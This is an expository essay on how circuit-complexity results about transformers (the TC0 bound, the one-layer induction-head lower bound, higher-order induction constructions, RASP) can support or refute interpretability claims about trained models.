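# What Proofs About Computational Limits Can Tell Us About the Mechanisms Inside Neural Networks

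## How a proof about an architecture can bear on a claim about a trained model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, so interpretability researchers try to recover it by measuring and altering the network's internal signals. Complexity theorists instead start from the network's design and prove that a network with that design cannot compute certain functions, whatever its weights.

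Most of this theory concerns the transformer, the architecture behind essentially all large language models. Recurrent networks, which read an input one piece at a time and carry a memory of fixed size, have a separate theory. A proof about an architecture covers every network built on it, including those nobody has trained, whereas an interpretability experiment covers only the few networks it examines. A proof can therefore rule out a candidate algorithm before anyone examines the model's internals. However, the proof may not apply to a trained model, because the network it describes usually differs at least slightly from the one actually running.

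### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives a formal description in which the input layer turns the token at each position into a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding a code for the token to a code for its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position on its own.

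An attention head multiplies every vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j gives a score, which the softmax function converts into positive weights that sum to one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{key}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, multiplied by one more matrix. In models that generate text, the sum includes only position i and earlier positions. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

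Heads and feed-forward blocks add their outputs to the vector they received, so each position carries a running sum through the layers. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream. Components affect one another through it, so a head in the second layer can use whatever a head in the first layer added. After the last layer, an output layer converts the final vector into a yes-or-no answer or the next token.

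Theorists describe a transformer by its resources. Depth is the number of layers. Because each layer needs the output of the one below, depth is also the number of steps that must happen in order during one forward pass, a single trip from input to output. Precision is the number of bits p that store each number. Kolaitis and Sengupta define width as the product of the number of heads, the vector length d and the precision, but many other authors use the term for d alone. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and vectors of 768 numbers. The input length n is not one of these resources. The same weights process short and long inputs, and the theory lets n grow without limit while the depth stays fixed.

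### Claims about mechanism

In complexity theory, majority is the function that takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns yes if the string has more 1s than 0s. A transformer can compute it with one attention head. The input layer represents each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1. The head gives every position the same score, so in a string of length n each position gets weight 1/n, and the head outputs the mean. The output layer returns yes if the mean is positive. For the string 11010, the mean is 1/5, so the answer is yes.

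Like that description, a claim about a trained model's mechanism names parts of the network, states what each part computes, and explains how the results combine to give the output. Good performance on majority would not establish the claim, since several heads might each count part of the string, or the network might rely on a pattern in the test strings that happens to correlate with the right answer.

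Researchers have three standard ways to look inside a trained network. In probing, they train a small classifier on the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) to predict a quantity such as the count of 1s so far. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that quantity, though the network may not use it. In ablation, they remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measure how far performance falls. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy selected activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

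He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used patching in *Same behavior, different mechanism* to measure how much mechanism can vary among networks that behave the same way. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then searched each network for the smallest set of internal units that, when patched alone, switched the output to the other input's answer more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models varied in the same way. On a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence, the smallest set was three attention heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture but different random starting points. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

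In the same paper, he and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain, each of four noisy units, whose outputs after a fixed delay have exactly the same probabilities for every input. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the two apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials. Evidence about mechanism must come from something other than input and output, and a theorem about the architecture is one possible source.

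### Constructions and impossibility results

The expressivity of an architecture is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) distinguish expressivity from trainability, which concerns the settings that training reaches. They point out that a network cannot learn what it cannot express.

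A construction is an explicit setting of weights, or a program that translates into one, which proves that an architecture can compute a function. The one-head recipe for majority is a construction. An impossibility result is a proof that no setting of the weights, within stated resources, computes the function. Write $T_\theta$ for the transformer with weights $\theta$ and f for the function. A construction proves

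$$\exists \theta \; \forall x : \; T_\theta(x) = f(x)$$

and an impossibility result proves the negation,

$$\forall \theta \; \exists x : \; T_\theta(x) \neq f(x).$$

An impossibility result holds for every setting of the parameters $\theta$, so it automatically applies to a trained model, which is one particular $\theta$. A construction shows that some $\theta$ computes the function, and only an experiment can show whether the trained model resembles it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects such constructions and, for the ones built from feed-forward blocks, lists whether the network computes the function exactly or approximates it. For instance, a feed-forward block can compute any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits exactly, but the catalogue's construction for multiplying two numbers is only approximate. The paper describes its constructions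 as a source of mechanisms that transformers "might implement", which is about the right strength of claim, since a construction gives the experimenter something to look for.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

To prove what transformers cannot do, theorists compare them with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of its inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families that contain one circuit for each length n. They usually require the family to be uniform, which means that a single simple procedure can produce every circuit in it. A circuit complexity class is the set of problems that some family can solve within given limits on size and depth.

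AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. One such problem is checking whether a string contains two 1s in a row. A separate AND gate checks each neighbouring pair, and one OR gate combines the results, so two levels of gates are enough for a string of any length.

TC0 allows one more type of gate, which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1, so majority is trivially in TC0. Majority is not in AC0, because circuits with a constant number of levels of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it on all input lengths only if the number of gates grows faster than any polynomial. Theorists have known this since the early 1980s, and it remains one of the few proven separations in this part of the field.

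NC1 limits every gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n. The standard example is finding the net effect of a long sequence of shuffles of five objects. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then keep pairing the results until one shuffle remains, after about log n rounds. As *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts, Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is complete for NC1, meaning every other problem in the class reduces to it. A constant-depth threshold circuit for composing shuffles would therefore put all of NC1 inside TC0.

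Every TC0 problem is in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can do the work of a majority gate. NC1 in turn lies inside LOGSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a working memory that grows only as log n:

$$AC^0 \subsetneq TC^0 \subseteq NC^1 \subseteq LOGSPACE$$

### The bound on a single forward pass

Most of the later arguments rely on a theorem that Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a 2023 paper on what they called the parallelism tradeoff. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's version, a transformer whose numbers have O(log n) bits for an input of length n, meaning at most a constant times log n, recognizes only languages in TC0. A language here is a set of strings, and a transformer recognizes it if it answers yes on exactly those strings.

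The theorem assumes that the numbers of layers and heads stay constant as the input length n grows, that every number in the computation fits in O(log n) bits, and that the transformer answers after one forward pass, without writing intermediate text. It assumes nothing about training, so it applies to any weights that meet these conditions.

The proof translates a transformer into a circuit by replacing each operation in a layer (the matrix products, the softmax, the weighted sum, the feed-forward block) with a small constant-depth circuit that performs it. Most operations involve only a few numbers of log n bits. The weighted sum is harder because it adds n numbers, and constant-depth circuits need majority gates to do that. If the circuit for one layer has depth c, stacking the circuits for L layers turns the whole transformer into a threshold circuit of depth cL. This depth is constant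 because neither c nor L depends on n.

Logarithmic precision is a compromise between constant and unlimited precision. With a constant number of bits, a head can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough input, because the weight on each of the n positions, 1/n, rounds to zero. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with constant precision recognize only languages in AC0. With unlimited bits, a single number can hold any amount of information, and transformers can do things that no real machine can. Telling n positions apart takes about log n bits, which is 17 bits for the 128,000-token inputs that GPT-4 Turbo accepted.

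The bound is also close to the best possible. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2024 result by Li and colleagues that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input length. Excluding more functions requires further assumptions, such as a small number of layers or narrow vectors.

### Whether TC0 and NC1 really differ

The theorem puts transformers inside TC0. Concluding that they cannot compose long sequences of shuffles also requires knowing that NC1 contains a problem outside TC0. Most complexity theorists believe it does, but for decades nobody could prove it. AI systems have settled several old questions in complexity theory during 2026, so any statement about whether this one is still open should include a date.

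In August 2026, it was still an open question whether TC0 differs from NC1. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that nobody knew whether TC0 is strictly smaller than LOGSPACE, and a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have settled that, since NC1 lies between the two. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolve 372 open problems, by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's count in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). No title in his index of the theory results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), announces a separation of TC0 from NC1. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks as the field's most important result of the year. That theorem is about algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply, rather than the threshold circuits that define TC0, and it does not settle whether TC0 differs from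 NC1.

Lower bounds against NC1 are scarce. In *Applicative theories can count* (10 November 2026), Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis noted that nobody knows whether the functions computable in NC1 differ even from those in the counting hierarchy, a class that contains NP and is thought to be vastly larger than NC1. Fortnow gives one reason such proofs are so hard in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). Proving P ≠ NP, which was still open when he wrote, would require showing that every possible set of neural network weights fails, along with every other efficient algorithm. TC0 versus NC1 is a different question and seems easier, but none of these announcements settles it. As of early December 2026, the separation should count as a conjecture, though it could be proved or refuted at short notice.

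### From a theorem to a conclusion about a model

Suppose a model gives the right answer on 99% of test inputs up to length 200. A theorem can refute an explanation of this measurement, but not the measurement itself. If a theorem appears to rule out what the model does, then the theorem's assumptions do not describe the model or the task.

Suppose we explain a model's behavior by claiming that one part of it, with certain resources, runs an algorithm that computes f on every input. If an impossibility result shows that nothing with those resources computes f, the explanation is false. We can repair it by including more parts of the network, dropping the claim that the algorithm works on every input, or letting the computation run beyond a single forward pass. Each repair corresponds to a valid form of inference from a proof to a mechanism.

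If a single component is too weak for a task, an explanation of how the model does that task should include more components. A feed-forward block has access to only one position, so it cannot compute majority by itself, and any correct account of a model that computes majority must include attention. This follows directly from the definitions, but other limits are harder to prove. For example, a one-layer transformer of modest size provably cannot do what an induction head does (find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it), which suggests that layers cooperate. Both results imply that several components must work together, but patching and ablation are needed to identify those components and how they divide the work.

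A trained network can score well on a task that its architecture cannot compute at every input size. It must then be using a method that fails on some larger inputs. For example, Kolaitis and Sengupta list a theorem that transformers in which every head puts all its attention on exactly one position recognize only languages in AC0, so none of them computes majority at every length. If such a transformer gets every string of up to 40 bits right, its method works for short strings but does not extend to all longer ones. In fact, it must make mistakes at infinitely many lengths. If it erred at only finitely many, we could take the equivalent AC0 circuits, replace those at the faulty lengths with lookup tables, and obtain AC0 circuits for majority, which do not exist. This proof does not show where the first mistake occurs, so finding it requires testing longer inputs. The best-known application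 of this kind of argument to ordinary transformers concerns the composition of permutations, and it depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1.

The limit to TC0 holds for one forward pass, and it still holds if the model writes only O(log n) intermediate tokens before it answers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with polynomially many tokens, transformers (in a slightly idealized form) can solve every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If a model correctly computes a function outside TC0 at all input lengths, it must do part of the computation through the tokens it writes, and the number of tokens must grow faster than log n.

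That argument depends on the phrase "at all lengths". A model tested only on short inputs might solve them inside the forward pass, without using the written text, by a method that fails on longer ones. The theorem is consistent with either possibility, so the experimenter has to determine whether the model uses the text, for instance by suppressing it and checking at what length accuracy collapses. Even if the model needs the text, the theorem does not show that a human reader could follow the computation in it.

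### Where the inference can break

Many proofs replace softmax with hard attention, in which a head attends only to the position with the highest score. Under the theorem about heads that pick a single position, majority is impossible, but the one-head recipe computes it with ordinary softmax. Applying the theorem directly to language models would therefore rule out a mechanism that works. Some analyses also omit layer normalization, a rescaling step that practical transformers apply around each attention and feed-forward block, though Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can change expressivity drastically. However, Strobl and colleagues cite an argument that one variant, average-hard attention, in which tied positions share the weight equally, is a fair approximation to what trained transformers do. How much an idealization matters has to be checked case by case.

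Most impossibility results also hold only for inputs above a certain length, which may be very large. For example, the theorem about constant precision implies that a network that stores numbers in 16-bit half-precision format cannot spread attention evenly over an unlimited input. But the smallest positive number in that format is 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, so the weight 1/n does not round to zero until n passes 33 million. Rounding errors will make the mean less accurate well before that, but at a length of 100 the theorem has no bearing on what the head does. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of how language models that accept images answer counting questions about diagrams, states that its theory predicts how the amount of written reasoning must grow with the size of the drawing, "not what a finite model does at n = 36".

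Strobl and colleagues answer the objection that real inputs always have a maximum length. They argue that fixing a maximum makes every language finite, which erases the distinctions between classes that the theory studies, and that the practical maximum keeps rising. They also observe that some of the predicted difficulties appear at quite modest lengths. These points are fair, and they justify using the asymptotic theory as a guide to where to look, but they do not establish a bound at length 36.

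A theorem about exact computation does not limit average accuracy. An impossibility result means only that, for every setting of the weights, the network gets at least one input wrong. For example, suppose a function answers yes only if all 50 bits of a string are 1. A network that always answers no is wrong on just one of the 2⁵⁰ possible strings (about a quadrillion), and a random test set would almost certainly miss it. A high score is therefore compatible with a proof that the architecture cannot compute the function. Ruling out high average accuracy requires a separate proof about typical inputs.

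Some of these proofs also depend on unproven conjectures. The argument that constant-depth transformers cannot compose long sequences of permutations assumes that TC0 does not equal NC1. If they turned out to be equal, every conclusion about mechanism drawn from that argument would need another defence. Similarly, *Seeing vs. Counting* classes certain counting questions as out of reach for any polynomial amount of written reasoning, but only by assuming that no small circuits solve a whole class of hard counting problems.

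Such assumptions can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that every algorithm for the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, and theorists had proved many lower bounds that depend on it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved it false, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who credits both OpenAI and Anthropic with the refutation, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he responded by cutting his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. These small adjustments suggest that refuting one conjecture need not make related ones much less credible. Still, an interpretability researcher who relies on TC0 ≠ NC1 should state it as a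 premise.

Training does not always find the functions that an architecture can express, so the absence of a theorem ruling out a mechanism does not show that a trained model has it. Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, is in TC0, and transformer constructions for it exist. Yet Strobl and colleagues cite experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. Limits on depth or precision do not prevent a transformer from computing parity at those lengths, so the failure comes from the training process, which a theory of expressivity does not cover.

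## Induction heads and the one-layer limit

Interpretability researchers found induction heads before theorists had proved anything about them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed small language models with attention layers but no feed-forward blocks. In a model with one such layer, they found that each head adjusts the probability of a next token using only the current token and one earlier token. Ten of the 12 heads were largely copying, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and making those tokens more likely.

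The current token and the earlier token together determine how strongly an attention head attends, but the earlier token alone determines what the head outputs. A head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also makes "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights.

### The circuit in two-layer models

With two layers, a more general mechanism appeared. Given the string D A B C A, the model should predict B next, because B followed A earlier. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at position 3 then contains the information that the current token is B and the previous token was A.

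The induction head is in the second layer and operates at position 5. Its query comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from the previous-token head's output, so the key at position 3 also represents A. The query matches that key, and the head attends to position 3 and copies B into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the output of one head changes the keys of another.

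Induction heads still attended to the right places when tested on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help. The weights were also consistent with the induction-head account, since the matrix that compares queries with shifted keys favored identical tokens and the output matrix favored copying.

Two layers also permit a different algorithm if the residual stream contains position codes. A first-layer head at position 5 could find the earlier A and copy its position, which a second-layer head could then use to attend to the next token. Both algorithms need two layers, and the evidence for the previous-token version comes from the weights and attention patterns.

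### The link to in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training to see how much induction heads matter. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this measure jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed them, and their in-context learning never rose much.

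In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models and rate their evidence for those models as correlational. The claim that induction heads cause in-context learning is therefore much better supported for small models than for large ones.

A single layer should not be enough to form an induction head. A head computes its attention score from the two positions it compares. An induction head has to attend to a position because of the token before it, but in the first layer the key at that position contains no information about the preceding token.

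That is a good argument about a single head, but it does not rule out many heads in the same layer, together with a feed-forward block, reaching the right answer in some other way. Ruling that out requires an impossibility result.

### The proof by communication complexity

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, supplied such a proof. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that came right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They show that a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits per number can do this for all inputs of length n only if

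$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product must be at least some constant times n. The query, key and value at a position may be any functions of that position and its token, and any function at all may turn the result of attention into the output. The theorem therefore covers models with a feed-forward block after the attention layer.

The proof uses a problem called INDEX. Alice holds a string of k bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob holds a number i* between 1 and k and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing i*, and Bob sends nothing back. Her message must be at least k bits long. If it were shorter, there would be fewer possible messages than strings, so two different strings would produce the same message. Those strings differ at some index, and if Bob held that index, he would give the same answer for both and be wrong for one of them.

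Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob can use it to solve INDEX by building an input from the symbols 0, 1 and ?, in which their tokens alternate:

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \cdots e_k\, f_k\, ?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to ? and all the other e's to 0. If Alice's bits are 1011 and Bob's index is 3, the string is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. The only earlier ? is followed by Alice's third bit, so the correct output at the last position is the answer to INDEX.

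Bob wants to compute that output, but he does not know Alice's tokens. At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average, which splits into Alice's part and Bob's part:

$$Y = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}, \qquad A = \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s(f_i)}\, V(f_i), \qquad Z_A = \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s(f_i)}$$

Here $s$ is the attention score between the final ? token and a given token, $V$ is the given token's value, and $B$ and $Z_B$ are the same sums over Bob's tokens and the final ? token. Alice and Bob both know the query because it comes from the final ? token, so Alice can compute $A$ and $Z_A$ by herself.

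She sends Bob the average $A/Z_A$, which is m numbers, and $\log Z_A$, which is one more. Rounding each to 3p bits keeps Bob's error within $2^{-p}$, too small to change the model's output. Bob adds his own part, repeats this for all h heads, runs the rest of the network at the last position and reads off the answer. The whole message takes at most Chmp bits for some constant C. Since INDEX requires k bits and n = 2k + 1, it follows that

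$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The protocol works because the keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her own tokens. In a two-layer model, a previous-token head would already have written Bob's tokens into her positions, and she could not compute her share of the second layer without knowing where he put the question mark.

Theorists have reused the reduction for other tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies it to a model that must find the only edge leaving a given vertex, with the number of edges in place of the input length.

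### How little two layers need

Two layers with one head each can solve the task with vectors of constant length and O(log n) bits of precision, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than the input length n. A one-layer model's size must grow in proportion to n, while a two-layer model's need only grow with log n, which is why Sanford and colleagues call the gap exponential. Later papers have sometimes misstated the theorem, which is about softmax attention. *Momentum Attention* (2026), for instance, presents it as a result about hard attention and gives the required width as exponential in the sequence length rather than linear.

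Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, wrote down explicit weights for a two-layer model:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_k w_E(k)\, w_1(k)^{\top}, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_k w_U(k)\, \big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^{\top}$$

The vector $p_t$ is the code for position t, $w_E(k)$ and $w_U(k)$ are the input and output codes for token k, and $w_1(k)$ is the code for token k after the first head passes it to the next position. When the codes are nearly orthogonal, each matrix works as a lookup table. $W_K^1$ matches each position with the one before it, $W_K^2$ matches the current token with its passed-on code, and $W_O^2$ turns the token the second head attends to into a prediction of that same token.

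They then trained a simplified two-layer model, in which some weights stayed at random values, and checked how many of these pairings each matrix had stored. Training closely recovered the construction, learning the output matrix first and the previous-token matrix last. When they added a feed-forward layer and trained everything together, the match became slightly worse late in training. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that a trained network resembles a construction. Elhage and colleagues had already described the circuit, though, so the mathematics made a known mechanism precise.

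### What the theorem excludes at practical sizes

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads computes 64 numbers before a final matrix maps them to the full vector. Alice only has to send those 64 numbers for each head, so m = 64 is a fair choice. At 16 bits per number, the product is 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288 bits. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, and an input of 1,023 tokens contains only 511 of Alice's bits. Her message can easily hold them, so the theorem rules nothing out at this length.

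With the constants from the proof, the threshold is higher. Alice sends 65 numbers per head at 3p = 48 bits each, or 37,440 bits in total, so the argument produces a contradiction only when the input exceeds about 75,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary lowers the threshold because each of Alice's tokens can carry more than one bit. With about 50,000 possible tokens, as in GPT-2, each carries roughly 15.6 bits, and the threshold drops to about 4,800 tokens. At 1,023 tokens, Alice's share of the input is about 8,000 bits, which still fits in her 37,440-bit message.

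A related theorem in Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), *Transformers on Markov Data*, gives explicit constants. To predict the next symbol from the last three, in sequences of length T over three symbols, a one-layer model with H heads and vectors of d numbers must satisfy

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3.$$

For a model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, the left side is 12,674, so this theorem rules out the model only for inputs longer than about 38,000 tokens.

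### Why small one-layer models fail anyway

One-layer models fail on much shorter inputs than that. Bietti and colleagues generated character sequences containing certain trigger characters. Each trigger kept one successor throughout a sequence, but its successor varied between sequences. A two-layer model predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

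The main experiments used sequences of 256 tokens, a vocabulary of 65 and vectors of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one head of that size has a product of 2,048 bits, while Alice's 127 tokens carry at most 762 bits. If the one-layer model had similar dimensions, the theorem does not explain why it failed.

The theorem allows a crude one-layer solution at this size. The head attends equally to every position, and each position writes its token into a separate slot in the output vector. The vector at the last position then contains the whole string, and the output function looks up the answer. The theorem allows this because its proof counts only the bits that pass through attention and puts no limit on the output function. In a real model, a feed-forward block of modest size would have to do the lookup, and training would have to find its weights. Both seem unlikely, but the theorem does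 not show that either is.

Bietti and colleagues suggest that a single attention layer has difficulty with interactions among three positions. Induction involves the current token, its earlier copy and the token after that copy, but an attention score compares only two positions. The "keep … in bay" errors have a similar source. This explanation fits the results better than the size bound does, but Bietti and colleagues offer it only as a possibility.

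Some of the 55% may come from simple counting. A trigger's successor appears every time the trigger does, so a model that favors frequent characters will sometimes be right.

Measurements inside deeper models also suggest that the first layer does not solve the task on its own. In *Phase Space Attention* (2026), a linear probe on the activations after one ordinary attention layer identified the next token 0.86% of the time, against 0.78% by chance. The probe found no sign of an answer that the output layer could use directly, though it would miss one that only a nonlinear function could read.

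### Letting one layer see the previous token

If the problem is that keys lack information about their neighbors, supplying it should fix one-layer models. Olsson and colleagues tested this with what they call a smeared key, in which each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

The function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1, and training sets α separately for each head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they had lacked before, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. This experiment is better evidence about mechanism than the comparison between one-layer and two-layer models, because models of different depth also differ in many other ways.

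The change also breaks the proof. The key at each of Alice's positions now depends partly on Bob's neighboring token, so she can no longer compute her sums alone. Induction therefore requires the previous token to affect the key before the head compares keys with queries, which takes an extra layer in a standard transformer.

Several groups have designed architectures with the one-layer limit in mind. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites the one-layer theorem and examines whether slightly adjusting attention would let a single layer do induction. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) studies attention combined with convolution. A convolution over keys computes each key from several neighboring positions, so shifting keys by one position is a special case. The modified attention in *Phase Space Attention* makes the previous token directly available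 through the key. A deep model with this attention can do induction in one layer or in the usual two, and ablation showed that the one-layer route in the first block contributed to the answer. An interpretability researcher who assumed that every induction head depends on an earlier previous-token head would misread such a model.

The communication argument also assumes limited precision, because otherwise Alice could pack all her bits into one number. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) uses a different method to prove one-layer limits without this assumption, but for related tasks such as applying a function twice. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that k heads in one layer cannot follow a chain of k + 1 links, regardless of vector length or numerical precision. For ordinary induction,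 which has a single link, this result implies only that the layer needs at least one head.

### Matching several previous tokens

An ordinary induction head matches one token. Matching the last k tokens often gives a better prediction. A head that does this finds every earlier place where the same k tokens appeared in the same order and checks what came next. Theorists call it a kth-order induction head and study it on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols.

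For k = 1, trained models behave as expected. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues found that during training, transformers first predict from how often each symbol has appeared in the sequence, then switch abruptly to counting which symbols have followed the current one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced the circuit in a trained model and found the familiar two steps, in which the first attention layer combines each state with the previous one and the second does the matching.

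For larger k, the obvious construction uses two layers with k heads in the first, so that one head attends one position back, another attends two back, and so on. Experiments by Edelman and colleagues seemed to confirm that k heads were necessary, since their single-head models did no better than matching one token. But when Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues trained for longer, a two-layer model with one head per layer learned chains of order 4, and a three-layer model learned order 8, the highest they tried.

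Their theory explains how researchers could have expected otherwise. They proved that an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer cannot form an induction head of order 4 or more, and that a three-layer one cannot form an induction head of order 6 or more. The proof assumes that attention in the earlier layers depends only on position, not on the tokens themselves. The models that exceeded these limits also had feed-forward blocks and layer normalization, so the bound did not apply to them. An interpretability researcher who relied on this proof about a simplified architecture would have looked for heads that the real model did not need.

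With those extra components, one head can pack several tokens into a single vector by giving each distance a different weight. Suppose k = 2, with weight 3 on the older token and weight 1 on the more recent one. If the text ends in A B, the vector has 3 in the A coordinate and 1 in the B coordinate. An earlier place right after A B has the same vector, so their dot product is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. But a place right after A A has 4 in the A coordinate, which gives a dot product of 12, so the head would attend more to the wrong place. Layer normalization fixes this by scaling every vector to length one. The correct match then scores 1 and the wrong one about 0.95, and multiplying the scores by a large constant makes the head attend almost entirely to correct matches.

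Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues used three layers with one head each. The first two compute one vector for the k tokens ending at each position and another for the k tokens just before it, and the third compares them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to two layers with one head each, for any k. The first layer's head computes the vector for the k preceding tokens, and the feed-forward block derives the other vector from it. The oldest token has a larger weight than all the others combined, so the block can pick it out, subtract it, and add the current token.

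This construction saves layers and heads but requires more precision, about log T + k bits per parameter for a sequence of length T. With powers of three as weights, matching eight tokens combines weights that differ by a factor of up to 3⁷ = 2,187, close to the limit of what a 16-bit half-precision number can resolve. The construction is therefore a plausible mechanism only for short contexts, even though the theorem covers every k.

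Ekbote and colleagues also trained a two-layer, single-head model on chains of order 3. In the first layer, attention increased steadily from the most recent of the three previous positions to the oldest, and was zero for anything earlier. Nothing in the task favors the oldest token, so this pattern is a fairly specific sign of the construction. The second layer's attention closely resembled the ideal matching pattern. The attention maps do not show whether the feed-forward block performs the subtraction. Establishing that would require probing or patching.

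## Copying, retrieval and the programs that generalize to longer inputs

An induction head is enough to copy a string with no repeated tokens, because it looks up the current token in the original and finds only one successor. If a token occurs twice with different successors, the lookup has two possible answers.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found that small transformers copy strings longer than any they saw in training much more reliably when no token repeats. Models trained on strings of up to 40 distinct tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly, but models trained on strings of only two symbols failed on longer ones. Membership in the class TC0 cannot explain the difference, because both tasks belong to it. A much better predictor is whether the task has a short program in a language that imitates a transformer.

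### RASP and C-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced that language, RASP, in 2021. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value per position. Element-wise operations change each value separately, as a feed-forward block does. *Select* compares the current position with each earlier one and marks those that pass a test, such as holding the same token. *Aggregate* then averages the values at the marked positions, so together the two operations model an attention head. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

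RASP also allows arbitrary arithmetic on positions, which trained transformers handle badly. For example, a RASP program can halve a position number, but position codes learned on 20-token inputs may not support halving at position 50. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L, in which all numbers are small integers and the only operations allowed on positions are comparing two of them and moving one step forward or back.

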